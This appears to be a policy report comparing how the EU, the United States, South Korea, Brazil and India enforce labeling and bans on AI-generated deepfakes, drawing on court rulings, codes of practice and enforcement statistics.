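Staffing is another constraint. A New York Times investigation, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that budget and staff shortages had hampered enforcement of the Act, and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. In the same issue, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complains that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, though he was reacting to AI hacking incidents, not to unlabeled media. An office with few staff and a series of security breaches to deal with is unlikely to prioritize missing watermarks.

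Large fines could partly compensate for this. Suppose a provider with €2 billion in turnover saves €1 million by leaving out the marks. The maximum fine is €60 million, so a 1 in 60 chance of punishment would be enough to deter it if the authority imposed the full amount. However, research on deterrence finds that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and companies have not yet seen anyone punished.

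### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, after input from more than 180 stakeholders. The Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Reed Smith (2026).

Section 1 requires providers to mark content with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The requirements are simpler for plain text, which cannot carry metadata. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark the text its Claude models write.

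Section 2 is for deployers. If a visual label on a deepfake is impracticable, they may use a spoken or written disclaimer instead. They may also use a common set of EU icons. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) analyzes the March draft, which had one icon for content made entirely with AI and another for existing content that AI had partly altered. A basic icon could carry custom text or lead to further details.

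A company that signs a section of the code must accept every commitment in it. It can withdraw later by sending a letter from an executive of the same rank as the one who signed, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

Signing the Code changes how authorities supervise a company, but not the company's duty. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a fine because of their commitments. A company that does not sign may have to compare its own methods with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

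About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 signed both.

The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. Amazon, Apple, Adobe, xAI, TikTok, Midjourney and ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, are not on the list. Amazon was among the first signatories of the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025), so its absence does not reflect a general refusal to sign EU codes.

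A company's absence from the list is weak evidence of how it behaves. Adobe helped found the coalition behind C2PA, and its tools attach Content Credentials, so it may already follow much of the Code. Absences matter more for voice cloning and photorealistic images, where a large supplier outside the Code can choose its own marking method, which authorities then have to assess separately.

The deployers' list is even less informative about deception, because the organizations on it have reputations to protect and few of them would have posted deceptive synthetic media without a label anyway. They include Lufthansa, Bulgari, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, along with many small consultancies and Greek news sites. Fourteen entries are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media.

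### Synthetic media under the Digital Services Act

Article 50 does not cover platforms, but the Commission can act against them under the DSA. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into risks from generative AI under digital laws other than the AI Act. The investigation concerned whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building xAI's chatbot, Grok, into its service, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. Labeling would not have resolved the case, which is about making and spreading those images.

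Uuk reports that the Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI therefore has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the DSA, in addition to marking its output under the AI Act.

The DSA's expectations on labels are less strict than a binding rule. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) traces them through the supporting documents. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms clearly label deepfakes and keep the label when users re-share them. Under the 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have committed to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI. None of these documents specifies what a label should look like or how well a platform must detect fakes, so a violation is hard to prove even though, according to the paper, platforms had labeled only a third of the deepfakes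 that experts identified.

However, when a platform restricts a post or an account, the DSA requires it to give the user a statement of reasons, and platforms send copies to the Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. Sekwenz filtered the database for the content type "Synthetic Media" and found 153.1 million statements from 25 September 2023 to 28 April 2026.

| Measure the platform reported | Statements | Share |
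|---|---|---|
| Removing the content | 129.79 million | 84.8% |
| Demoting it, so that fewer people see it | 19.08 million | 12.5% |
| Labeling it | 1.42 million | 0.9% |
| Other limits on visibility | 1.16 million | 0.8% |
| All other measures, including restrictions on accounts | about 1.7 million | 1.1% |

Platforms reported about 91 removals for every label, but these figures are not evidence that platforms delete synthetic media instead of labeling it.

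A statement records a platform's action and the category the platform chose for the content. If Facebook deletes an AI-made advertisement for a fake investment scheme because it is a fraud, and describes the content as synthetic media, the database records one removal, although the use of AI was not the reason for it. If a thousand accounts post the same advertisement, the database may gain a thousand statements about one fake.

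Labels are probably underreported because platforms file statements when they restrict something, and a routine "AI-generated" notice doesn't obviously restrict a post. TikTok could label millions of videos without filing a statement for any of them. Sekwenz therefore cautions that the low number of reported labels cannot show how often platforms label synthetic media.

Facebook accounts for 77% of the statements and Instagram for 20%. With Threads included, Meta's platforms account for 98%. X accounts for 1.8%, and the other services that Sekwenz names, including Pornhub and the freelance marketplace Upwork, have marginal shares. TikTok and YouTube are among the largest platforms in the EU and carry a great deal of AI video, so Meta is very unlikely to host 98% of synthetic posts. The most likely explanation is that Meta's automated systems use the "Synthetic Media" category routinely, while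 other companies file similar cases as ordinary video or image content.

In the database, platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of these cases. Reports from users and from trusted flaggers (expert bodies whose reports platforms must prioritize) prompted very few. The DSA suggests that platforms let users flag deepfakes, but few of the cases seem to have begun that way.

Like the Chinese totals, the 153 million statements measure enforcement activity, not whether deception fell. They are still more useful than the CAC's announcements, because they separate removals from labels and anyone can check the breakdown. The individual statements are also useful to users. In the EU, Tang, whose answer a Chinese platform hid as undeclared AI text, would have had a statutory right to the reasons and would not have needed a court to order an explanation.

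### The personal-use exemption

The AI Act does not require people to label deepfakes they make in a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and lawyers disagreed about how broad this exemption is. On a narrow reading, the exemption would cover a joke for the family but not a video that millions can watch. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that it could apply to a large share of social media users.

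The Commission chose the broad reading in its July guidelines. Its examples of exempt use include generating deepfakes and distributing them on social media in a personal capacity. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts in connection with a business, trade, profession or freelance work.

Whether the exemption applies depends on facts about the poster that a viewer cannot see. An authority that finds an unlabeled flood video on an anonymous account cannot tell whether the video needs a label until it learns who runs the account and whether the account earns money. Because the exemption depends on earnings, the labeling duty covers people who post for profit, who are the most likely to respond to a penalty, but not people who post out of a grudge.

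Article 50 also does not cover people who only re-share a file. If a news site republishes a private person's flood clip, neither has to label it under that article. The Commission encourages professional distributors to inform their audiences and notes that other laws or professional codes may require broadcasters to do so.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Market surveillance authorities normally check products, and they could not investigate everyone who uses a face-swapping app. A broad labeling duty on private speech would also invite the selective enforcement that critics describe in China. The Commission points out that the provider must still mark the file, even for a deepfake on a family Christmas card, and that national laws such as those on fraud or privacy still apply.

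That reply relies on platforms to read the marks and show them to viewers. But the Commission only "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip them after upload. Platforms' own rules may do more, because Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to enforce their terms and conditions. A platform that tells all users to disclose AI content must therefore apply that rule to private users as well, though it can avoid this duty by not adopting such a rule.

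### Where "AI-generated" begins

Video producers now routinely use AI for subtitles, noise removal, lighting and beauty filters. Requiring a label for every such use would put labels on nearly everything and tell viewers little, while requiring one only for fully generated content would miss a real video with a swapped face. Sekwenz argues that labeling should depend on whether AI materially changes how an audience should take the content, and that the categories "real" and "fake" are too crude for this.

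According to Reed Smith, many deployers waited for the final guidelines before deciding what to label because the draft's concept of a deepfake was so broad.

According to the Commission's answer, a provider must mark anything that goes beyond standard editing, but a deployer needs a visible label only for a deepfake. Whether content counts as a deepfake depends mainly on whether it could mislead its likely audience. The table applies these thresholds to a few examples.

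| Content | Provider's machine-readable mark | Visible label by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage with the noise removed and the colors corrected | No | No |
| AI-made cartoon of a historical event | Yes | No |
| Realistic AI video of a flood, made by a news site | Yes | Yes |
| The same AI video, made by a private person without pay | Yes | No |
| Realistic flood made in a game engine without AI | No | No |

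The game-engine flood falls outside the AI Act. A platform may still have to address it as a risk under the DSA, whose wording covers manipulated content however it was made.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a deepfake can also show an invented subject, as long as that subject could plausibly exist or have existed. A fake flood in an invented valley therefore counts, and so does a photorealistic portrait of a person who never existed.

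The definition excludes impossible scenes with no potential to mislead, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese. Whether content could mislead depends partly on whether its likely audience includes children, older people or others who know little about AI. The maker's intentions are irrelevant. The AI video of a gorilla defending its young from a crocodile, which the CAC objected to in May, would probably need a label in the EU if a professional account had posted it, but the Shiba Inu working as a chef probably would not.

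Commercial and journalistic content gets stricter treatment. An advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-made landscape needs no label if it does not mislead buyers about the car, but an AI image that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. Removing a passerby from a photograph is normally trivial, but using AI to substantially edit the background of a news picture may not be.

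Some borderline cases remain, such as a fully synthetic video with a human voice-over, which would fit neither of the two icons in the March draft. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that platforms face a larger problem, because the Commission wrote its guidelines for deployers, who know they used AI, and the guidelines give little help to someone looking at an unfamiliar file.

The guidelines are also not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it can't do so until a dispute reaches it.

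## The United States' enforcement record

American judges have ruled on several election deepfake laws, while there have been no cases yet under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Most of the rulings went against the states, with federal judges striking down or blocking laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. The surviving laws have led to complaints and lawyers' letters more often than to penalties. The best-known penalty for a political deepfake, a $6 million fine, came under a law about fake caller ID.

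### Election deepfake laws in the 2026 midterms

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026. The laws in 28 of them require a disclosure, and an ad that carries one can keep running no matter how false it is, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even if they are labeled. Colorado and Washington require a metadata tag as well as a visible or audible label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

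Louisiana passed two disclosure laws in 2026. One requires a clear warning on ads that use AI to show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. Violators who damage a candidate's reputation or deceive voters face a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The law excludes candidates for federal office. The other law covers campaign calls that clone a public figure's voice and sets civil fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation.

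From 1 June 2026, Maryland made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread a deepfake that creates materially false information, with an intent such as influencing someone's vote. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, and the law does not define that harm.

Many campaigns did not label their AI ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI as of 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. The ads without an AI disclaimer made up 69 percent of the total and 78 percent of the spending. The real share without one may be higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. These figures are not violation rates, because they include ads for federal races, ads in states without a labeling law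 and uses of AI that impersonate nobody.

The average ad on the list cost about $490,000 to run, so Louisiana's maximum fine of $2,000 would add 0.4 percent to that cost. Any deterrence has to come from the threat of prison or bad publicity.

Opponents of the advertisers, not regulators, started nearly all the known cases:

- *New York.* An ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, strolling through a park. It did not mention AI, although state law requires a disclosure. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August, as Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports.
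- *Texas.* Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's campaign ran AI-made ads of an opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September. The campaign later removed the ads and called the video "obvious parody".
- *Washington.* Democrats demanded the withdrawal of a mailer from a Republican-backed committee that showed a state senate candidate burning someone's pants, according to Santos (2026), in *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law*.
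- *Colorado.* State senator Cathy Kipp filed the first complaint under the state's 2024 disclosure law, over a video by the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank. The secretary of state's office agreed to investigate, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state's deepfake disclosure law*.

None of these complaints had led to a reported fine or conviction when the press covered them. The Texas complaint also depends on when the state's ban begins. The ban covers the 30 days before an election, and Goodwin argues that they should be counted back from the start of early voting (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). Under the usual reading, the ban for the 3 November election begins on 4 October, after the ads had run.

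Election cases are urgent because a penalty imposed after the vote cannot help a candidate who has already lost. Kipp complained on 5 August, 90 days before the vote. By October the matter was in court, and CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) describes the case as precedent-setting. Montana tried to solve this timing problem by letting candidates request an injunction and directing judges to hear those requests before other business, according to Montana Code Annotated's *Injunctive and civil relief* (2025).

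Colorado has also addressed the difficulty of proving that a clip is synthetic. Under *8 Colo. Code Regs. § 1505-6-25*, officials may presume that someone made a video with generative AI if a complaint describes a potential violation and the accused does not provide substantial evidence of how they made it. In Tang's case, the Beijing Internet Court instead required the platform, as accuser, to explain its finding. Colorado's rule makes cases easier to bring, and it is less harsh than it sounds because a campaign usually has the original files, unlike a person who typed a short answer.

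Private letters have had little effect. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over AI videos that showed her saying things she never said. Walker reports that Van Orden replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

### *Kohls v. Bonta* and California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it as parody. Governor Newsom denounced the video and in September signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers brought the case. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and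 Rumble filed similar suits.

AB 2839 applied to people who posted digitally made or altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person, showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or prospects. It also covered fake footage of ballots, voting machines and election officials. Almost anyone who received such a post could sue, and satire was lawful only with a label.

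Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, leaving only a disclosure duty for audio-only content. He struck down the whole law on 29 August 2025 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*.

AB 2839 regulated speech by its content and viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. It also fell outside the traditional exceptions to free speech. Defamation law compensates people for actual harm, and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie, while AB 2839 needed only a likelihood of harm. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

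California passed the first part of the test because Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. The law failed the second part because the state had not shown that milder measures would not work. Mendez suggested several in his order: limiting the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, letting only harmed candidates sue, paying to educate the public, or relying on fact-checking and crowdsourced notes. California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract, but Mendez found the evidence for the alternatives more persuasive.

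In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California separately rejected the label requirement for satire as compelled speech. The label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls's lawyers said that a label of that size would not fit on the screen. Mendez wrote that such a label would "kill the joke". This part of the ruling has little bearing on a small label on a deepfake that was never meant to be funny. But it matters for all labeling rules, because a more noticeable label interferes more with what the speaker wants to say.

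AB 2655 required large platforms to remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The law also required labels on some other deceptive election posts. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides state law. He did not need to rely on the First Amendment.

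California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. It filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the challengers responded in March. The briefs concern AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to stand. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. X argues that Section 230 covers every decision about whether to edit, remove or post users' content, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. If the court agrees, it will be hard for a state to require platforms to judge and label users' posts, as China does.

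### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

A federal court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. The legislature had exempted broadcasters and cable operators but refused to exempt parody and satire, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Montana's case is a better test of labeling because the state's law, Senate Bill 25, required a disclosure on election deepfakes rather than banning them. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reports that the bill's sponsor, Janet Ellis, stressed this point. Dan Bartel's political committee had sent mailers that added LGBTQ imagery to real photographs of three candidates. All three complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, and Bartel sued.

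Just before the hearing in August 2026, the commissioner concluded that the mailers were satire and moved to dismiss all three complaints, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. The institute suspects that the state was trying to avoid a ruling. Judge Susan Watters still ruled in September that the law is probably unconstitutional. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) notes that the law applied to negative ads. The same one-sidedness counted against AB 2839, so Montana might do better with a rule that also covers flattering deepfakes. The ruling is preliminary, but it shows that a disclosure law can be vulnerable in court even if it lets the ad run.

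Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes is still in force. During the voting period and the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, it prohibits spreading deepfakes to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban covers labeled deepfakes too, so the lawsuits over it have not tested whether a state can require labels.

Kohls and a state representative, Mary Franson, brought the first challenge. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to suspend the law because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

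X brought the second lawsuit against Minnesota's deepfake law. The trial court paused X's constitutional claims during the Franson appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim for lack of standing, meaning that X had not shown the law was likely to harm it. The ban covers only people who knowingly spread a deepfake to hurt a candidate or sway a vote, and X's lawyer admitted that the company doesn't do that, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The dismissal left the law in place, but if X cannot break it merely by hosting other people's deepfakes, the law gives X little reason to look for them.

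| Law | What it required | Ruling | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No deceptive election media; large label on satire | Violates free speech (August 2025) | Struck down |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms remove or label election deepfakes | Section 230 overrides it (August 2025) | Struck down; appeal apparently pending |
| Hawaii | Limits on election deepfakes, no parody exemption | Violates free speech (January 2026) | Struck down |
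| Montana SB 25 | Disclosure on negative election deepfakes | Probably violates free speech (September 2026) | Preliminary ruling |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Ban, with or without a label | Challenger waited too long; X lacks standing on Section 230 | In force |

### California's AI Transparency Act and federal preemption

No lawsuit to enforce California's marking duty for providers appears to have become public in the four months after the duty took effect. Only state and local government lawyers can sue, and the September amendments removed some of the grounds they could have used.

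The act is in a stronger position than the election laws. Its remaining mark is invisible, so it can't spoil a joke, and it applies to every image, video or sound clip an AI system makes, whatever the subject. The closest precedent also favors the state. In March 2026, in a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, Judge Jesus Bernal found that another California law probably does not violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the decision). That law makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Like the marking duty, it requires a company to state facts about its own product, which is different from requiring a campaign or a satirist to add a warning to a political message.

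The platform duties, which start in January, are more open to legal challenge. X could argue that showing provenance data is a publishing decision that Section 230 protects. California could reply that the platform only has to pass on what the file already contains, without judging whether the post is true. No court has settled this question.

State labeling laws also face a threat from the federal government. The Trump administration wants one national policy for AI, and an executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. Congress can, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation,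 and no law overriding the states had passed by early December 2026. Companies must therefore comply with state laws for now, though those that expect federal preemption have a reason to put off expensive compliance work.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the call. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who had nothing to do with the call.

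The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million because it had vouched for the caller ID without proper checks. The FCC had ruled in February that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent before using one.

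New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer separately, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. The defense argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Kramer wanted to warn people about AI. A jury acquitted Kramer on every count in June 2025. It was unclear then whether Kramer had paid the FCC.

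The Kramer case is the most complete American example of enforcement, from the deception to the penalty, and labeling played no part in it. A disclaimer would have defeated the purpose of the call, as it would for anyone determined to deceive. Investigators were able to trace the call through the network to Lingo and then to Kramer because telephone companies keep records of who placed a call. China's implicit label and real-name rules are meant to make videos traceable in the same way. The fine on Lingo may matter most for deterrence, since a phone company expects to stay in business and has more to lose if it fails to check another call.

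### Intimate images and forged endorsements

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, the federal law that deals most directly with deepfakes, does not require labels. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and can seek more than $50,000 per violation. Any penalties under the act will be evidence about removal, not about whether labeling works.

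Minnesota went further in May 2026 and banned AI "nudification", the making of fake nude pictures of real people. The legislature passed the ban with one vote against. The company xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and the court twice refused to block it. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), delay was again part of the reason, since the judge thought a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued earlier.

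Prosecutors can also use much older laws. In June 2026 they charged a former candidate for New York City Council with forgery over fake endorsements and news articles, allegedly made with AI and posted on social media (ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026)). As in the Chinese police cases, the accusation concerns what the fakes claimed, not a missing label.

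### The free-speech objection

Opponents of these laws argue that the state should not decide which political messages need a warning. The Liberty Justice Center, which supports the challengers, argues in *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* that laws forcing platforms to silence or label speech cannot stand while open debate remains a workable alternative. The objection has force when rivals can file complaints. The Montana candidates' complaints were pending for months before the regulator decided the mailers were satire, and a small committee without free legal help might have stopped sending them.

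Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that a narrow definition of AI lets a liar switch to another tool, while a broad one catches ordinary photo editing. They propose punishing narrow kinds of election deception whatever the tool. Some states have already avoided this problem, since California's AB 2839 covered anything digitally created or modified and Maryland's ban includes "other digital tools". But the less a law depends on the tool, the closer it comes to punishing lies in general, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that even deliberate lies can be protected speech.

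The best argument for disclosure rules comes from *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a decision that free-speech advocates usually like. The Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the rule that political ads must name their sponsor, because disclosure lets voters judge a message without preventing anyone from speaking. Requiring an AI disclaimer on paid ads is a modest extension of that rule. California still requires one under AB 2355, which makes political committees state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

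The argument is much weaker for private individuals. The Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that Ohio could not punish a woman for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. Someone who posts a homemade political video is more like that woman than like a campaign with a media budget.

A disclosure rule therefore has the best chance of surviving if it covers paid ads, applies to flattering deepfakes as well as hostile ones, exempts obvious satire and asks for a short factual statement in ordinary type. Such a rule would reach the ads that Wesleyan counted, whose sponsors are mostly known and have reputations to protect, but not the people who worry election officials most. Gardner and Cleland cite a report by Los Angeles County's registrar that someone used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary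 to support claims of fraud. AB 2839 had specifically covered such footage but had been struck down by then. Even if a labeling law had been in force, an anonymous poster trying to pass off the clip as evidence would not have labeled it.

Mendez's narrower alternative, a ban on lies about how and when to vote, would be easier to defend in court and would cover a call much like the one in New Hampshire. But Kramer's acquittal shows that convictions are uncertain even when the caller has confessed.

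## Enforcement in South Korea, Brazil and India

South Korea enforces the kind of rule that American judges have mostly struck down. It bans campaigning with realistic AI-made sound, images or video in the 90 days before an election, even if the material is labeled. Before that period, the same material is legal if labeled. The National Election Commission (NEC), which runs the country's elections, has counted the posts it found in three elections in a row. Brazil also combines a ban with a labeling duty, but divides them differently. India sets a very short deadline for platforms to remove content.

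### What the three countries require

South Korea came close to relying on labels alone. In the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's party used an AI avatar of him that gave cheeky answers to voters' questions and was popular with people in their 20s and 30s. A few months later, some of the party's local candidates used an avatar of Yoon to fake the new president's endorsement. The National Election Commission could do little because election law had no penalty for it. When a parliamentary committee discussed the problem in November 2023, it first leaned toward allowing AI content with a clear label, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The committee moved to a ban after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse.

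Jang's objection does not obviously support a ban, because a ban needs a definition just as much as a labeling rule does. Lawmakers looked at California's 60-day restriction but copied the 90-day period from an existing rule on when legislators must stop publishing reports of their own work, so its length had little to do with deepfakes.

The definition is broader than the EU's. It covers virtual sound, images and video made with AI that are hard to distinguish from reality, whether or not they resemble a real person. The NEC's casebook on election law (2026) explains how officials apply it. Content can be covered even if a careful viewer, or one who knows about deepfakes, could spot the fake. A cartoon character speaking in a candidate's real voice can count if the whole scene could be mistaken for a real event. Text is exempt, and so are pictures edited by hand in a program such as Photoshop,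 unless the editor used its AI features.

The ban covers only campaigning. A legislator may still use a deepfake to report on their work in parliament, but a supporter who makes one about that work is campaigning and breaks the law.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which both writes election regulations and judges cases, adopted its AI rules in February 2024 as Resolution 23.732. Campaigns must label material made or manipulated with AI. They may not use synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's face or voice to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's consent. The "AI Yoon" avatar would be illegal in a Brazilian campaign even with a label, while in South Korea a labeled avatar is legal until 90 days before the vote.

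India's rules apply beyond elections. The amendment to its IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 requires companies whose tools generate realistic synthetic media to label it prominently and embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer, which is more than China requires of its platforms.

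South Korea has also had a general labeling law since 22 January 2026, when its AI Basic Act took effect. The act applies to AI businesses but not to people who post synthetic media, and the maximum fine for breaking its transparency duties is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so it is too early to tell whether they deter violations.

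### South Korea's election counts

*Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) gives the interior ministry's figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2026 figure comes from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* and covers the period up to a week before the vote. The police figures come from *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026), which reports the totals the police announced on 4 December 2026, after the six-month time limit for prosecuting election crimes had expired.

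| Election | Illegal deepfake posts | People the police investigated | People sent to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 388 | – | – |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

The 2026 total was growing by about 210 posts a day in late May. At that pace it would have reached roughly 11,800 by polling day.

Nearly all of these posts led only to a deletion request. By 20 May 2026 the NEC had asked platforms to delete 8,832 posts, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. It had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation.

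Reports disagree about which case came first. OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), an AI-written summary, describes action against three people before the 2025 presidential election. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reports that the first enforcement came in December 2025, when the NEC fined two people in North Gyeongsang province 5 million won each (about $3,400) for breaking the labeling duty. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the first complaint to the police came in February 2026.

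The election dates probably explain at least the fines. The deepfake provisions took effect in late January 2024, less than 90 days before the April election. The 2025 presidential election was called with about 60 days' notice after President Yoon was removed from office. Labeled deepfakes were not legal at any point in either campaign, so the run-up to the June 2026 vote was the first nationwide test of the labeling duty.

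### Why the count rose

The number of illegal posts rose 27-fold between 2024 and 2025. It is tempting to conclude that there were 27 times as many fakes, but the count is the product of three things:

count = *F* × *s* × *d*

Here *F* is the number of realistic AI-made campaign posts, *s* is the share that officials find, and *d* is the share of found posts that they treat as violations. If all three tripled, the count would rise 27-fold.

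There were almost certainly more fakes. Image and video generators improved a great deal in that year, and a presidential race attracts more material than a parliamentary one. The NEC was also worried enough about people making pictures for fun to issue a warning in April 2025, during the craze for profile pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli.

Officials also searched harder. The NEC and its regional offices set up special teams on 9 April 2025, eight weeks before the presidential vote. For the 2026 elections, the NEC had a 440-member team working from December. Ahn reports that the government also developed a detection model with about 92 percent accuracy for use in those elections. That figure does not separate missed fakes from false alarms. False alarms matter more under a ban than under a labeling rule, because they lead to requests to delete genuine videos and not just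 to wrong labels. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission increasingly depends on its detection program because staff cannot tell many videos from real footage. The same official said group chats on messaging apps such as KakaoTalk are hard to monitor, so the count leaves out much of what people share there.

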